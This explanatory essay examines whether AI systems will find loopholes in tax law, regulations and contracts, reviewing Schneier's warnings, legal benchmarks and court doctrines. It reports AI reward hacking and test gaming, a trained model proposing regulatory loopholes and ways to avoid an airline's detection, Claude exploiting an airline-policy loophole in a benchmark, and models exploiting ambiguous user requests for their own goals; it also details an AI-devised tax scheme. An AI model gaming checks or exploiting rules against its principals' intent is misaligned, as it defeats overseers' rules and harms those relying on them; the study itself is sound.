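# AI loophole-finding as a threat to law, contracts and rules

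## What is the worry, and who raised it?

The people who write laws, regulations and contracts cannot foresee every case, so these rules have loopholes, which let someone comply with the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Lawyers, accountants and bankers make a living from finding loopholes, but the search takes skilled people a long time, which has limited how many they find. Since at least 2018, several writers on technology have warned that artificial intelligence will remove this limit. AI systems already find flaws in computer programs. If they can do the same with statutes, they may find loopholes faster than legislatures, courts and tax authorities can close them.

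Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at Harvard Kennedy School, gave the fullest version of this warning in *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021). One of his examples is the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a tax scheme that people devised without AI. A US technology company assigned its intellectual property rights to foreign subsidiaries, then used a combination of Irish and Dutch companies to move the profits to places with little or no tax. The scheme exploited a loophole that no legislature had intended, created by the interaction of several countries' tax laws. Schneier says Google and Apple used it, and cites an estimate that US companies avoided nearly $200 billion in US taxes in 2017 through tax avoidance of all kinds.

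Tax avoidance means arranging one's affairs to owe less tax within the wording of the law. Tax evasion means breaking the law, for instance by hiding income. The line between them can shift after the fact, because many countries have anti-avoidance doctrines that let a court or tax authority disregard a transaction that fits the wording but has no real purpose beyond saving tax.

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule in this narrower sense fixes in advance what the law allows ("55 miles per hour"), while a standard leaves the judgment for later ("drive reasonably"). Someone who drives at 55 through thick fog follows the rule but defeats its purpose. Under the standard, the same driver would have to persuade a judge that 55 was reasonable.

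### Schneier's argument

Schneier defines a "hack" as a clever, unintended use of any system of rules that subverts the system's purpose at the expense of some other part of the system. He distinguishes hacking from cheating because hackers follow the rules. For example, the first hockey player to curve the blade of a stick could shoot faster and more accurately. This made the game more dangerous, but it broke no rule because nobody had thought to ban curved blades.

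Schneier first treats the tax code as a kind of software that takes in a year's financial information and outputs the tax owed. Like software, it has bugs. The drafters of the 2017 US tax law accidentally classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Security specialists call a bug that someone can exploit a vulnerability, and tax specialists call it a loophole. Schneier counts the death benefits error as only a bug, since nobody could profit from it. He expects the tax code to contain many loopholes because it runs to about 2,600 pages of statute, or some 70,000 with regulations and rulings, and much of its complexity is in how the parts interact.

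A patch, in software or in law, is a change that closes a known hole. Tax authorities can sometimes issue one quickly. The same 2017 law capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018, and taxpayers tried to avoid the cap by prepaying their 2018 bills. Before the end of 2017, the Internal Revenue Service ruled that in most cases this would not work. But some loopholes are in the text of the statute, so only the legislature can close them, which can take years.

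The second step concerns reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which an AI system scores well on the measure its designers train it on without doing what they wanted. In a simulated soccer game, a system that was supposed to score against a goalkeeper learned to kick the ball out of bounds. The goalkeeper then had to throw it back in, which left the goal empty. A programmer who wanted a robot vacuum to stop bumping into furniture rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back.

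Schneier's third step is that designers can never state a goal completely. Someone sent out for coffee will pour a cup or walk to a shop. They won't buy a plantation in Costa Rica or snatch a cup from the nearest stranger, and nobody has to tell them not to, because people fill the gaps in a request with shared context and goodwill. An AI system, he argues, lacks that context. Together, the three steps imply that an AI system given a goal and a body of rules with gaps will use those gaps whenever they lead to a better score.

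These premises are not equally strong. Reward hacking has been observed, though Schneier concedes that most of his cases come from simulations, where the programmers have specified every rule. The likeness between tax law and software is only an analogy, and Schneier himself says the tax code is deterministic "or at least it's supposed to be." When an official or a judge has to interpret a word, the same facts can lead to different results. The premise about context has aged most. In 2021 Schneier thought that AI that learns human values from humanity's writings was many years off. Language models have since learned a good deal of ordinary context from text, and would not buy the plantation in his example. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, since a system can recognize a rule's purpose and still work for someone who wants to defeat it.

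### Two routes, and what would change

Schneier sees two ways AI could end up exploiting rules. In the first, someone gives an AI system the world's tax codes or financial regulations and tells it to produce profitable hacks. In the second, the system finds a hack nobody asked for. He illustrates this with Volkswagen, whose engineers, without using AI, programmed cars to detect an emissions test and turn on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted nitrogen oxides, and nobody noticed the trick for years, until scientists at West Virginia University tested the cars on the road. If a company asked an AI system for engine software that maximizes performance and passes the test, the system might arrive at the same trick without recognizing it as cheating, and the company might never find out.

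For that reason, he thinks the second route is more dangerous. Volkswagen broke the law, so its engineers found a way to avoid being caught, not a loophole in the sense used here. The example still illustrates the mechanism, in which a system passes a test but defeats the test's purpose.

People have always looked for loopholes, so why should AI make a difference in kind? Schneier names speed, scale and scope.

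- **Speed.** A search that takes people months or years might take a computer days or seconds, while the institutions that respond to hacks work at a human pace. In a shorter version for Wired, *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), he doubts that the IRS could cope with dozens of new loopholes, let alone thousands.
- **Scale.** Once a method exists, software can repeat it cheaply. His early example is DoNotPay, an automated service that helped people overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets in cities such as London and New York.
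- **Scope.** AI systems already have a part in decisions about parole, loans and jobs. The more decisions people hand over, the more damage a hack of those systems can do.

The essay also describes a change in sophistication throughout, although he does not put it on the list. AI systems consider more types of solution than people do, and can follow solutions too complex for a person to keep in mind. They also lack some of the limits that restrain even ruthless people, who worry about their reputation and about punishment, and who run out of time.

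Schneier expected AI systems to find hacks in finance first. To find a hack, a system needs rules in a form it can process, a clear goal and feedback on its performance, and he thought financial rules came closest to meeting those conditions. He imagined giving a system the world's financial data, laws and news and telling it to make the maximum legal profit, and he guessed that this was not very far off. Tax law was another candidate because it consists largely of formulas, but he expected the ambiguity in some provisions to keep tax lawyers employed for the foreseeable future. Hacks of sports or the legislative process seemed remote to him.

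Schneier saw ambiguity as a protection against AI loophole-finding, but he also writes that systems which run on flexible norms have more loopholes than systems with rigid rules, because they are more open to interpretation. These claims are compatible because the effect of ambiguity depends on who is searching. A vague norm gives a human advocate more room to argue, but the AI of 2021 could compute very little from one. The protection he saw therefore depended on AI being bad at interpreting prose.

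### How his view has moved

The essay grew out of a book in progress, *A Hacker's Mind*, which was published in early 2023. The book develops the general account of hacking at length and again covers AI that hacks the legal system. Two shorter pieces cover points that the essay treats lightly. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, Schneier writes that a loophole nobody closes or approves slowly becomes normal practice, and that lobbyists sometimes then get it legalized retroactively. If so, a flood of loopholes would do lasting harm even if each one could be fixed. In a 2022 keynote to the security industry, covered in *Why AIs Will Become Hackers*, he addressed who would benefit, saying that the people who discover the new hacks in the tax code would be investment bankers.

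In 2021 all this was a forecast. In the Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers*, Schneier called it science fiction, though "not stupid science fiction", and thought we would probably know within a decade whether AI could find loopholes in tax codes. By May 2026 he was writing about it as a present concern. Anthropic had held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, which The Guardian published on 8 May 2026, Schneier was skeptical of the company's motives and pointed out that other models had comparable skill. But he accepted that Mythos could find such flaws, as Mozilla had used it to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

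He then turned to law, writing that the abilities that let these models analyze software almost certainly carry over to similar systems. He was confident that major investment banks were already secretly using AI to search tax codes for savings. Environmental and food-safety rules could be next. He thought the results would be worse than insecure computers, because a software vendor can patch a flaw in days, but a country generally takes years to amend its tax code, while lobbyists oppose the change. His example was carried interest, a tax break for investment managers that several US administrations have tried and failed to end.

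The mechanism has changed along with the date. In the 2021 essay, an optimizer worked on formalized rules, and ambiguity protected rules that were hard to formalize. In the 2026 essay, language models read the rules as written, so ambiguity no longer offers that protection. Attorneys and accountants will discard the many tricks that do not work, then justify the rest and market them to wealthy clients. This seems more realistic, but it is still a conjecture, because Schneier offers no evidence about the banks and reasons from software to statutes by analogy.

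By November he had something closer to evidence. In a short blog post, *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026), he pointed to researchers who had used language models to look for loopholes in German law. He judged the development "still in its early stages" but certain to come, a more cautious tone than in May. He has said from the start that defenders may gain in the end, and he has always worried most about the transition, when people use new tools on old rules.

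### Other versions of the warning

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, raised the worry before Schneier did, writing of "zero-day law exploits" in *Human Indignity* (2018). In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that the defenders do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. Yampolskiy started from a loophole that the legal scholar Shawn Bayern had described. A person sets up a limited liability company, signs an operating agreement under which the company will act as an algorithm determines, and then withdraws. The company survives without members, and the algorithm in effect exercises the company's legal rights, including the right to sue.

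Yampolskiy argued that a superintelligent system in that position would become a super-lawyer. It could find unknown loopholes, swamp opponents with frivolous lawsuits, detect flaws in existing contracts and draft new ones with backdoors that the other party would struggle to see. He expected every type of cyberattack to gain a legal counterpart, and called for a discipline of "Legal Safety" to match cybersecurity. He goes further on contracts than Schneier, whose 2021 essay gives them one sentence, saying that AI systems are already looking for loopholes in them. But Yampolskiy assumes a machine that is much more capable than any human lawyer and acts for itself, while Schneier assumes only a capable tool and a client.

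The warning reached a wider public through Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the social effects of technology. They barely discuss the subject in their talk *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which has had millions of views online, though people often trace the warning to it. Neither speaker mentions contracts or legal loopholes. Raskin remarks that "our laws are language" while discussing the power of machines that can tell persuasive stories. He also shows a language model finding a security flaw in an email server's code and writing a program to exploit it.

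Harris and Raskin made the claim itself in January 2024, in an interview with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, recorded for their podcast *Your Undivided Attention*. Harris listed legal loopholes, along with misinformation and cyberattacks, among the ways AI leaves democracies vulnerable. Raskin said that law is like a computer code that lawyers speak, so people can use AI to find all the loopholes nobody has discovered before, or lines of argument that drag a case out indefinitely. He called the result "institutional overwhelm".

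At the end of the interview, Raskin added an argument that neither Schneier nor Yampolskiy makes. He said that law is what can bind technology, including AI. If people use AI to break the legal system first, society loses its means of binding AI, "and we face a kind of checkmate." Rules for AI therefore have to be working before AI wears down the system that would enforce them.

This argument skips a step. A new way to avoid corporate tax does not weaken a statute on AI safety, and a legislature that has lost revenue to loopholes can still pass laws. Loopholes would amount to checkmate only if they lay in the rules that govern AI, or were so numerous that courts and lawmakers fell behind on everything. Tang's closing remarks in the *Your Undivided Attention* interview support the second possibility. Tang said that in cybersecurity, seizing and keeping control of a system is hard, while overwhelming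 it is much easier and carries little risk of retaliation, and that legal systems should expect attacks of that kind.

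## Can AI systems find loopholes today?

Researchers have tested both of Schneier's routes, in which AI systems find loopholes either on request or unasked. The best evidence for the first route comes from tax law, where past schemes are well documented and an expert can judge whether a new one works.

### Tax schemes on request

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) introduces Shelter Check, a dataset of 36 schemes that US taxpayers had used or could have used to reduce their tax. Of these, 29 come from the Internal Revenue Service's public list of suspect transactions, and most of the rest come from court cases. The public descriptions omit the steps for carrying out a scheme, so tax experts reconstructed them, which took at least nine hours per scheme. Each entry gives the relevant passages of law, the taxpayer's starting position and goal, the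 steps, and a legal analysis of why they might work. In 21 of the schemes, the saving comes purely from clever use of the legal text. The others postpone tax or shift income to someone who pays less tax.

The researchers first had models check these schemes against two standards. A "viable" scheme has enough legal support that a taxpayer who discloses it may avoid penalties, while a "correct" one would succeed if the IRS challenged it in court. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each called 34 or 35 of the 36 schemes viable, without seeing the expert analysis.

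That is less impressive than it sounds, because the models also accepted schemes that could not work. The researchers replaced one step in each scheme so that it would definitely fail. A tax expert would have rejected every broken version, but o3 accepted 12 of them, Gemini 14 and Claude 20. In early trials, the models even assumed facts they had not been given to make a scheme work. None of the three called a broken scheme correct in the final test, but only because the researchers had kept rewriting the broken steps until none of the models did.

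In another test, the models had to fill in one step missing from a scheme. At best, they got it fully right slightly more than half the time.

In the test closest to Schneier's worry, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to devise entire schemes. For each of the 36 known schemes, they received the legal passages, starting facts and goal, but none of the steps. A tax expert graded the answers from 0 to 3. An answer earned a 3 if it worked under those passages and made basic commercial sense, even if it looked nothing like the original scheme. o1-preview earned a 3 on 11 schemes and Claude on 7. Most of o1-preview's other answers earned a 0.

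The models probably weren't reciting schemes they had read about. Public descriptions of all 36 were almost certainly in their training data, yet both models fell short on more than two thirds of them. But the prompt gave the models the right provisions along with the goal, which spared them a good part of the search. A tax planner who wants a new loophole has to work out which few provisions, in hundreds of thousands of pages of tax law, will combine into one.

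One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, a pool of money that a bank invests for several participants, each of whom reports a share of the fund's gains and losses. The fund enters a straddle, a pair of opposite bets in which one side gains whatever the other loses. US law restricts claiming the loss on one side of a straddle while putting off the gain on the other. The scheme avoids that restriction by closing both sides within the same tax year. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the study.

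1. The taxpayer puts $900,000 into the fund and the other participants put in $100,000, so the taxpayer holds 90%. The fund enters a straddle. One side rises by $100,000 and the other falls by $100,000.
2. The fund disposes of the losing side. The taxpayer reports 90% of the loss, or $90,000.
3. The other participants pay in a further $8 million. The taxpayer's $900,000 is now 10% of a $9 million fund.
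4. In a later accounting period of the same tax year, the fund disposes of the winning side. The taxpayer reports 10% of the gain, or $10,000.

The straddle as a whole broke even, but the taxpayer has a net loss of $80,000 to set against other gains. The other participants report a net gain of $80,000, so the scheme saves tax overall only if they pay tax at a lower rate or have losses of their own to offset the gain.

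Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents for an earlier version of the scheme and found none. They think o1-preview is unlikely to have seen it in private tax-planning papers, which advisers guard closely. A court might still reject the scheme, since the expert graded it only against the passages in the prompt.

An expert had to pick this scheme out of 72 answers, and the models could not have done the sorting themselves. The researchers asked newer models to grade a sample of the schemes, and the models' grades agreed poorly with the expert's. The correlation was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude never gave a 0. Schneier leaves this sorting to attorneys and accountants. Many US tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour, and these results suggest that sorting would be a large part of the cost.

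Peter Fratrič, Nils Holzenberger and David Restrepo Amariles (2025) avoid some of this guesswork by letting virtual agents search a formal model of tax law for profitable sequences of actions. However, someone first has to translate the law into code, which is expensive.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also write that tax-minimization schemes cost the US government over $600 billion a year. They cite the IRS's projections of the "tax gap", which is the difference between the tax that people owe and the tax they pay on time. Someone with a working loophole never owes the tax, so this figure does not measure the cost of loopholes.

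The two models that invented schemes in these tests date from 2024, and the three that checked them date from 2025. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the frontier models of late 2026. *Law And Order* (2026) tested GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and five other models on 51 tax returns, but that task involves applying the rules as intended rather than finding loopholes. Models have become much better at other kinds of reasoning, so the 2025 scores more likely understate than overstate what current models can do with a tax code.

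### Planted flaws and real ones

Finding a flaw in a statute without being told what there is to gain is harder than tax planning, where the planner knows what the client wants. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tests models on this harder task. Like Yampolskiy, Sadler and Sherburn borrow the term "zero-day" from security. They use it for undiscovered flaws in the law that cause serious disruption immediately, before any court gets involved, and take weeks or months to fix.

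Their main example did not involve AI. Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but only in 2017 did people realize how this rule interacted with other countries' citizenship laws. The deputy prime minister had to resign, the government's majority was in danger, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. Nobody had found a way around the rule, so this was not a loophole, but spotting such a flaw takes much the same skill because the reader has to trace how several laws interact.

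To test for that skill, volunteer lawyers took real legislation and made small changes that broke it. In one puzzle, they altered a few definitions so that the act still read naturally but no longer covered conduct that most people would expect to be illegal. The models received the original and altered texts and had to explain what had gone wrong and why it mattered.

*Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) reports that six models from mid-2025 did badly on a set of nine puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the six, succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and o3 in just under 7%. All six models failed on four of the puzzles, and detection rates on the other five ranged from 3% to 30%. With so few puzzles, the averages are very uncertain, and the margin of error on Gemini's score runs from zero to more than 23%.

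The puzzles may have been easier or harder than real life. The lawyers had cut each act down to the sections that mattered, which helped the models. But each puzzle had only one accepted answer, so a model got no credit for finding a different flaw. The models also had no access to search or other tools, and Diakopoulos assumes that tools would help them do much better. Sadler and Sherburn expect human experts to score far higher, but they did not measure this.

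By October 2026, Ringe and Folkerts had used language models to search German law for real flaws rather than planted ones (*Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, 2026). They report finding "a substantial number" of vulnerabilities that, as far as they know, no one had recorded before. These are the cases Schneier pointed to in November. They published a selection that they believe would do no serious harm if exploited.

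In their published examples, Ringe and Folkerts used the models to find German regulations with parts that fail a formal requirement. The German parliament can pass a statute that lets the government fill in details by regulation. Under the constitution, each regulation must cite the statutory provision that authorizes it, and any part that the cited provision does not cover is void.

One of them concerns a council of medical experts that advises the labour ministry on which illnesses to recognize as occupational diseases. An amendment enacted on 16 July 2026 made the council's advisory materials confidential. The government's power to regulate how the council is organized comes from subsection 1a of a provision in the Social Code, but the amendment cites only subsection 1. If that citation is inadequate, the confidentiality rule is void, and anyone who wants to see the materials has a new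 argument for access.

Anyone can confirm the mismatch by comparing the published texts. It is less clear whether the mismatch makes the rule void, and Ringe and Folkerts say only that it "may be void". The government could defend the rule by pointing out that subsection 1a refers back to "the regulation under subsection 1".

This is a drafting error rather than a loophole in the strict sense, because a person who relies on it argues that the confidentiality rule has no force instead of complying with its wording. It also seems easier for a model to find than a new tax scheme, because the question is narrow and the answer lies in two or three documents. A lawyer could make the same comparison, but nobody is likely to pay one to make it for every regulation in force. The German work is therefore better evidence for Schneier's claims about speed and scale than for unusual legal creativity.

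### Loopholes nobody asked for

In all of these tests, people told the models to look for schemes or flaws. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would find loopholes when it was only trying to get a high score. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds that score well. A familiar problem with this method is reward hacking, in which the model scores well by exploiting a flaw in a game or test. Liu and colleagues call it societal hacking when the model exploits the rules of social institutions instead.

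Researchers built 72 simulated settings. For 32 of them, they took real regulations on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents, and undid the changes that authorities had made to close loopholes. They made up another 20 settings with planted loopholes, then created the last 20 by moving the same rules and loopholes into invented worlds.

In each setting, the model reads the rules and a scoring table and writes a plan in ordinary language. In the airline setting, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved and fifty points for arriving. A second AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions from a list that the first model cannot see, works out what would happen, and calculates the score. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a patch against it to the rules, so the model has to find something else. A plan that violates a patch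 earns nothing, and a plan that beats the best score so far earns extra. Nobody tells the model to look for loopholes, although the growing list of patches may suggest that it should.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model with downloadable weights. In its plans, the model rediscovered 61% of the patches they had removed from the real regulations. In the drug-patent setting, it found some of them in historical order. US law gives a brand-name drug company an automatic 30-month delay when it sues a generic competitor over a patent, and companies used to obtain several delays in a row. In 2003, Congress limited them to one. The model found that loophole first, then payments to competitors to stay off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. After that, it found tactics that Congress has so far only debated banning.

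However, the 61% means little without the comparison methods, which had the same number of attempts but did no training.

| Method | Real regulations | Made-up settings | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling many plans from the untrained model | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Prompting it again and again with the latest patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and mutating earlier plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |
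| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

*Share of the known patches that each method rediscovered, from Liu and colleagues.*

Sampling the untrained model recovered 54% of the real patches, so training added about seven percentage points. In the made-up settings training only tied for the best result, and in the invented worlds it did worse than simple sampling. Liu and colleagues explain that the planted loopholes are easy to exhaust, whereas real regulations still contain new ones after each patch. They also found that a model trained on the real regulations scored more than 15 points higher on the other two sets than models trained on those sets. This suggests that training teaches a general skill, but the figure is for the best of several saved versions of the model, which inflates the result.

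The study is better evidence that the model could already exploit rules than that training creates the habit of doing so. Its title overstates the evidence for the second claim. An ordinary model, asked only to score well under a set of rules, proposed loopholes often enough to cause concern. It may have remembered some of the loopholes in the real regulations, since these came from news reports, online forums and policy documents of the kind that models train on. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because sampling did best in the invented worlds.

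Liu and colleagues trained four other small models in the same way, and these recovered between 46% and 52% of the real patches. The researchers did not test any of the leading closed models. *can we rely on law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the performance "quite impressive" for a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B and predicts that the cost of finding loophole after loophole could fall rapidly within a year.

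The scoring is also open to some doubt. Gemini 3 Flash both ran the simulations and judged whether a plan matched a historical patch. Liu and colleagues had people check 100 of these judgments, and 93 agreed with the people's final verdict. But two human annotators working separately agreed on only 83, so what counts as a match is partly subjective. The researchers acknowledge that the model may give too much credit to broad plans.

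The winning plan in the paper's airline example includes ordinary travel advice: compare total costs, book seven to sixteen weeks ahead and use the browser's incognito mode. It also includes hidden-city ticketing, where a passenger going to Chicago buys a cheaper ticket to somewhere beyond it and gets off at the Chicago stopover. The plan, a single paragraph, counted as a match for nine of the ten historical patches.

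Hidden-city ticketing may not be a loophole, since an airline's terms can forbid it. The plan advises travellers to carry only hand luggage, because checked bags would go on to the final destination, and to keep their frequent flyer accounts off such bookings. Liu and colleagues interpret the second tip as a way to avoid the airline's detection system. If the terms ban the practice, the traveller is breaking a rule and hiding it, as Volkswagen did.

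When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described how the model found a loophole in an airline's policy during a benchmark where AI systems act as customer service agents. A customer wanted to change a basic economy booking, which the policy did not allow, so the expected response was a refusal. Claude noticed that the policy did allow cabin upgrades, and that the restriction on changes did not apply to the higher class. It proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flight.

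This fits the definition of a loophole, because every step complied with the policy but the result was what the policy was meant to prevent. The benchmark marked it as a failure. Anthropic presented it as creative problem solving, but acknowledged that the same behavior could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The customer had asked for help without asking for a loophole, but Claude was at least doing what the customer wanted.

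Models can also exploit an ambiguous instruction against the interests of the person who gave it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), Jio Choi, Mohit Bansal and Elias Stengel-Eskin gave models a goal of their own and an ambiguous user request that conflicted with it. The stronger models often chose the reading that suited their goal, and those that did so reasoned explicitly about both the ambiguity and the conflict.

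## Would a loophole found by AI hold up in court?

The main objection to Schneier's comparison of law with software is that a computer executes a program as written, even if the outcome is absurd, while a judge can consider what a statute was for and refuse such an outcome. A loophole is worth little if a court takes back the gain. Even Ringe and Folkerts, who found real flaws in German law, write that courts "absorb most exploits through interpretation".

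If Pasquale (2019) is right about legal language, a search that treats a statute as code will produce many loopholes that no court would accept. Programmers try to remove ambiguity from code, while law depends on the flexibility of ordinary language. Pasquale therefore expects most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code to fail, as attempts to turn every standard into a rule have failed. The article, *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, argues against replacing lawyers with software and does not discuss loopholes.

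### How courts refuse a tax loophole

US courts have been rejecting legal loopholes since at least 1935, when the Supreme Court decided *Gregory v. Helvering*. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another firm. If the company had handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she set up a new company, had the old one move the shares into it, and dissolved the new company within days, which left her with the shares. Tax law exempted transfers made in a corporate reorganization, and her steps fit the definition. The Court ruled that she owed the tax anyway, because the new company had no business purpose.

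Later judges built the economic substance doctrine on this and similar cases, and Congress wrote it into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. According to an article summarized on TaxProf Blog, a transaction must pass both parts of a test. It must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

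The test does not apply to every choice that saves tax. For example, a company may borrow money instead of issuing shares so that it can deduct the interest, and courts generally accept this. According to LexBlog, the US Tax Court has held unanimously that judges must first decide whether the test is relevant, using criteria that courts developed before 2010. An AI searching for loopholes would also have to predict whether a court would find the test relevant.

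Judges can also look past the label on a transaction. Cadwalader's *Tax Court Calls Bluff On Hedge Fund's Basket Option Contracts* (2025) describes a case in which a hedge fund manager bought options from an investment bank on a basket of securities. The bank owned the securities on paper, but almost all the gains and losses went to the manager. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the manager traded the basket with the same strategies it used for clients. The court held that the options amounted to owning the securities.

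Many other countries have a general anti-avoidance rule in their tax statutes. In Canada, a court asks whether a transaction produced a tax benefit, whether avoiding tax was one of its main purposes, and whether it abuses the provisions it relies on. The Supreme Court of Canada applied an earlier version of this rule in *Deans Knight* in 2023. A company had about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. Canadian law restricts the use of old losses once someone new acquires control of a company, which normally means a majority of the votes. An investor obtained most of the practical benefits of control by contract, without acquiring a majority of the votes. The arrangement complied with the restriction's wording but defeated its purpose, so the court denied the deductions.

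### Why the o1-preview scheme would probably fail

The tax scheme that OpenAI's o1-preview devised would face similar scrutiny. In a later article, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme call the scheme "probably a loser in court". They think it poses little danger to the US Treasury but should serve as a warning.

The likely reasons can be inferred from the IRS's *Common Trust Fund Straddle Tax Shelter* (2003), a notice about an older scheme. In that scheme, a common trust fund took offsetting positions in foreign currencies and sold the winning side while its only participants were investors who did not care about US tax. A month later the taxpayer bought 80% of the fund, which then sold the losing side and passed 80% of the loss to the taxpayer. o1-preview reversed the order, so its taxpayer takes most of the loss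 first and little of the later gain.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues call the new scheme "fundamentally different" from the old one, so the IRS notice does not settle whether it would hold up. The notice's main objections still seem to apply, though. The IRS argued that the offsetting positions left the fund no better or worse off and gave it no reasonable prospect of profit. It said an individual generally cannot deduct such a loss unless the transaction was meant to make a profit. It also warned that it might treat the fund as a partnership and divide the gains and losses according to the real economics.

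In the earlier illustration, the fund broke even but the taxpayer reported a net loss of $80,000. The taxpayer could reply that the other participants' $8 million was a real investment, and that the fund's accounting rules divide gains and losses by each participant's current share. That would explain the split but not why the fund entered a straddle, and a judge would want a reason other than tax.

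### Which parts of the law work like code?

Scott Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, accepts the objection for some areas of law and rejects it for others. The subtitle of the Lawfare article *Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026) describes loophole-finders as "machines that take rules more seriously than their authors". In the article, Shapiro recalls teaching a class with the computer scientist Ruzica Piskac on theorem provers and model checkers. A theorem prover works out what follows from a set of logical statements. A model checker searches the states a system can reach for one that violates a stated condition. Microsoft used a model checker to catch faulty device drivers, which were a common cause of Windows crashes.

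Suppose a government offers a grant to any firm with fewer than 50 employees, intending to help small businesses. A researcher writes the eligibility rule in formal logic, along with the separate condition that no owner with 50 or more employees in total should receive the grant. Software then searches for a case that satisfies the rule but breaks the condition, and finds an owner who has split a 90-person business into two firms of 45. The drafter can use that result to fix the rule, but a business owner can also use it to claim the grant twice.

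Shapiro considers this dual use inevitable. In an interview with TalksOnLaw, *Law as Code* (March 2026), he makes the same comparison with hackers that Schneier does. The accompanying course materials, *Scott Shapiro Interview*, describe how Shapiro's company translates the rules on employee benefit plans into formal logic. The software then derives an answer and lists the rules it used, so a person can check the reasoning.

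Shapiro warns against extending the method to negligence, due process, or undue influence over a will. Lawyers cannot reduce these questions to a list of conditions, and forcing them into logic would make the answers look more precise than they are. Language models may still help in areas such as securities regulation, where the answer depends on patterns in past decisions, but a lawyer has to judge what the models find.

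Shapiro has a commercial interest in the distinction, but it seems a sound guide to what formal methods can do. It is less useful for predicting which loopholes will survive in court. The reorganization rule in Gregory's case was fairly code-like, and the Court still looked to its purpose. A logical search can show that a transaction fits the provisions someone has translated, but not whether a judge will also apply a broader doctrine.

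### Contracts between sophisticated parties

Courts are more willing to hold people to a contract's wording when experienced companies and their lawyers have negotiated it. Shapiro's main example of loophole-hunting involves contracts of this kind and concerns covenants, the promises in a loan agreement that limit what the borrower may do.

J.Crew, a US clothing retailer, had a loan of about $1.5 billion, secured on assets that included its trademarks. Its parent company had debts due in 2019. The loan's covenants bound J.Crew's "restricted" subsidiaries but not its "unrestricted" ones, so lenders had no claim on anything an unrestricted subsidiary owned.

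1. The agreement capped how much J.Crew could invest in restricted subsidiaries that had not guaranteed the loan. In December 2016 J.Crew combined two allowances, of $150 million and $100 million, to move a 72% interest in its US trademarks to one of these subsidiaries in the Cayman Islands. It valued the interest at $250 million.
2. Another clause let such a subsidiary pass on what it had received in this way, with no further cap, even to an unrestricted subsidiary. The Cayman company did so, which put the trademarks beyond the lenders' reach.
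3. In 2017 J.Crew used the trademarks as security for new notes, which it offered to the parent's creditors in exchange for their old ones.

Each clause looked harmless alone, but together they created the loophole. The lenders disputed the transfer, but most settled in 2017 before a court ruled on whether the agreement allowed it.

Lenders then began asking for a "J.Crew blocker", a covenant that forbids moving important intellectual property to unrestricted subsidiaries. Some also removed the clause that J.Crew had used in the second step. These protections vary from loan to loan, and a blocker that covers only intellectual property does not protect other assets. In 2018 the retailer PetSmart moved more than a third of the shares in its online business, Chewy, out of its lenders' reach.

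Two rulings from 31 December 2024 show how much can depend on a few words. In both cases, a borrower and a majority of its lenders made a deal that pushed the other lenders down the queue for repayment. Serta, a mattress maker, relied on a clause that allowed an "open market purchase" of its loans, but a federal appeals court held that a private deal with chosen lenders did not qualify. The agreement of Mitel, a telecommunications company, allowed purchases without requiring an open market, and a New York appeals court let its deal stand.

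New York law, which governs many large loans, also reads a duty of good faith into every contract. This duty mainly stops a party from using its position to deprive the other of what the contract promised. In a 1995 case, a testing company suspected that someone else had taken a college entrance exam in a student's place. Its contract let the student submit evidence, and New York's highest court held that the company had to consider that evidence in good faith.

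The duty of good faith does not add protections that the parties left out. When the 1989 buyout of RJR Nabisco loaded the company with debt and reduced the value of its existing bonds, bondholders argued that the duty prohibited this. A federal court disagreed, because the bondholders could have negotiated a limit on new debt and had not. So for an AI system searching for loopholes, loan agreements resemble software much more closely than tax law does.

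### Loopholes that never reach a judge

The objection also assumes that someone brings the case. Blair-Stanek and colleagues point out that many tax schemes that may escape penalties would fail in court, and the taxpayers who use them hope not to be audited. A disclosed scheme may need only a "reasonable basis" in the law to avoid penalties.

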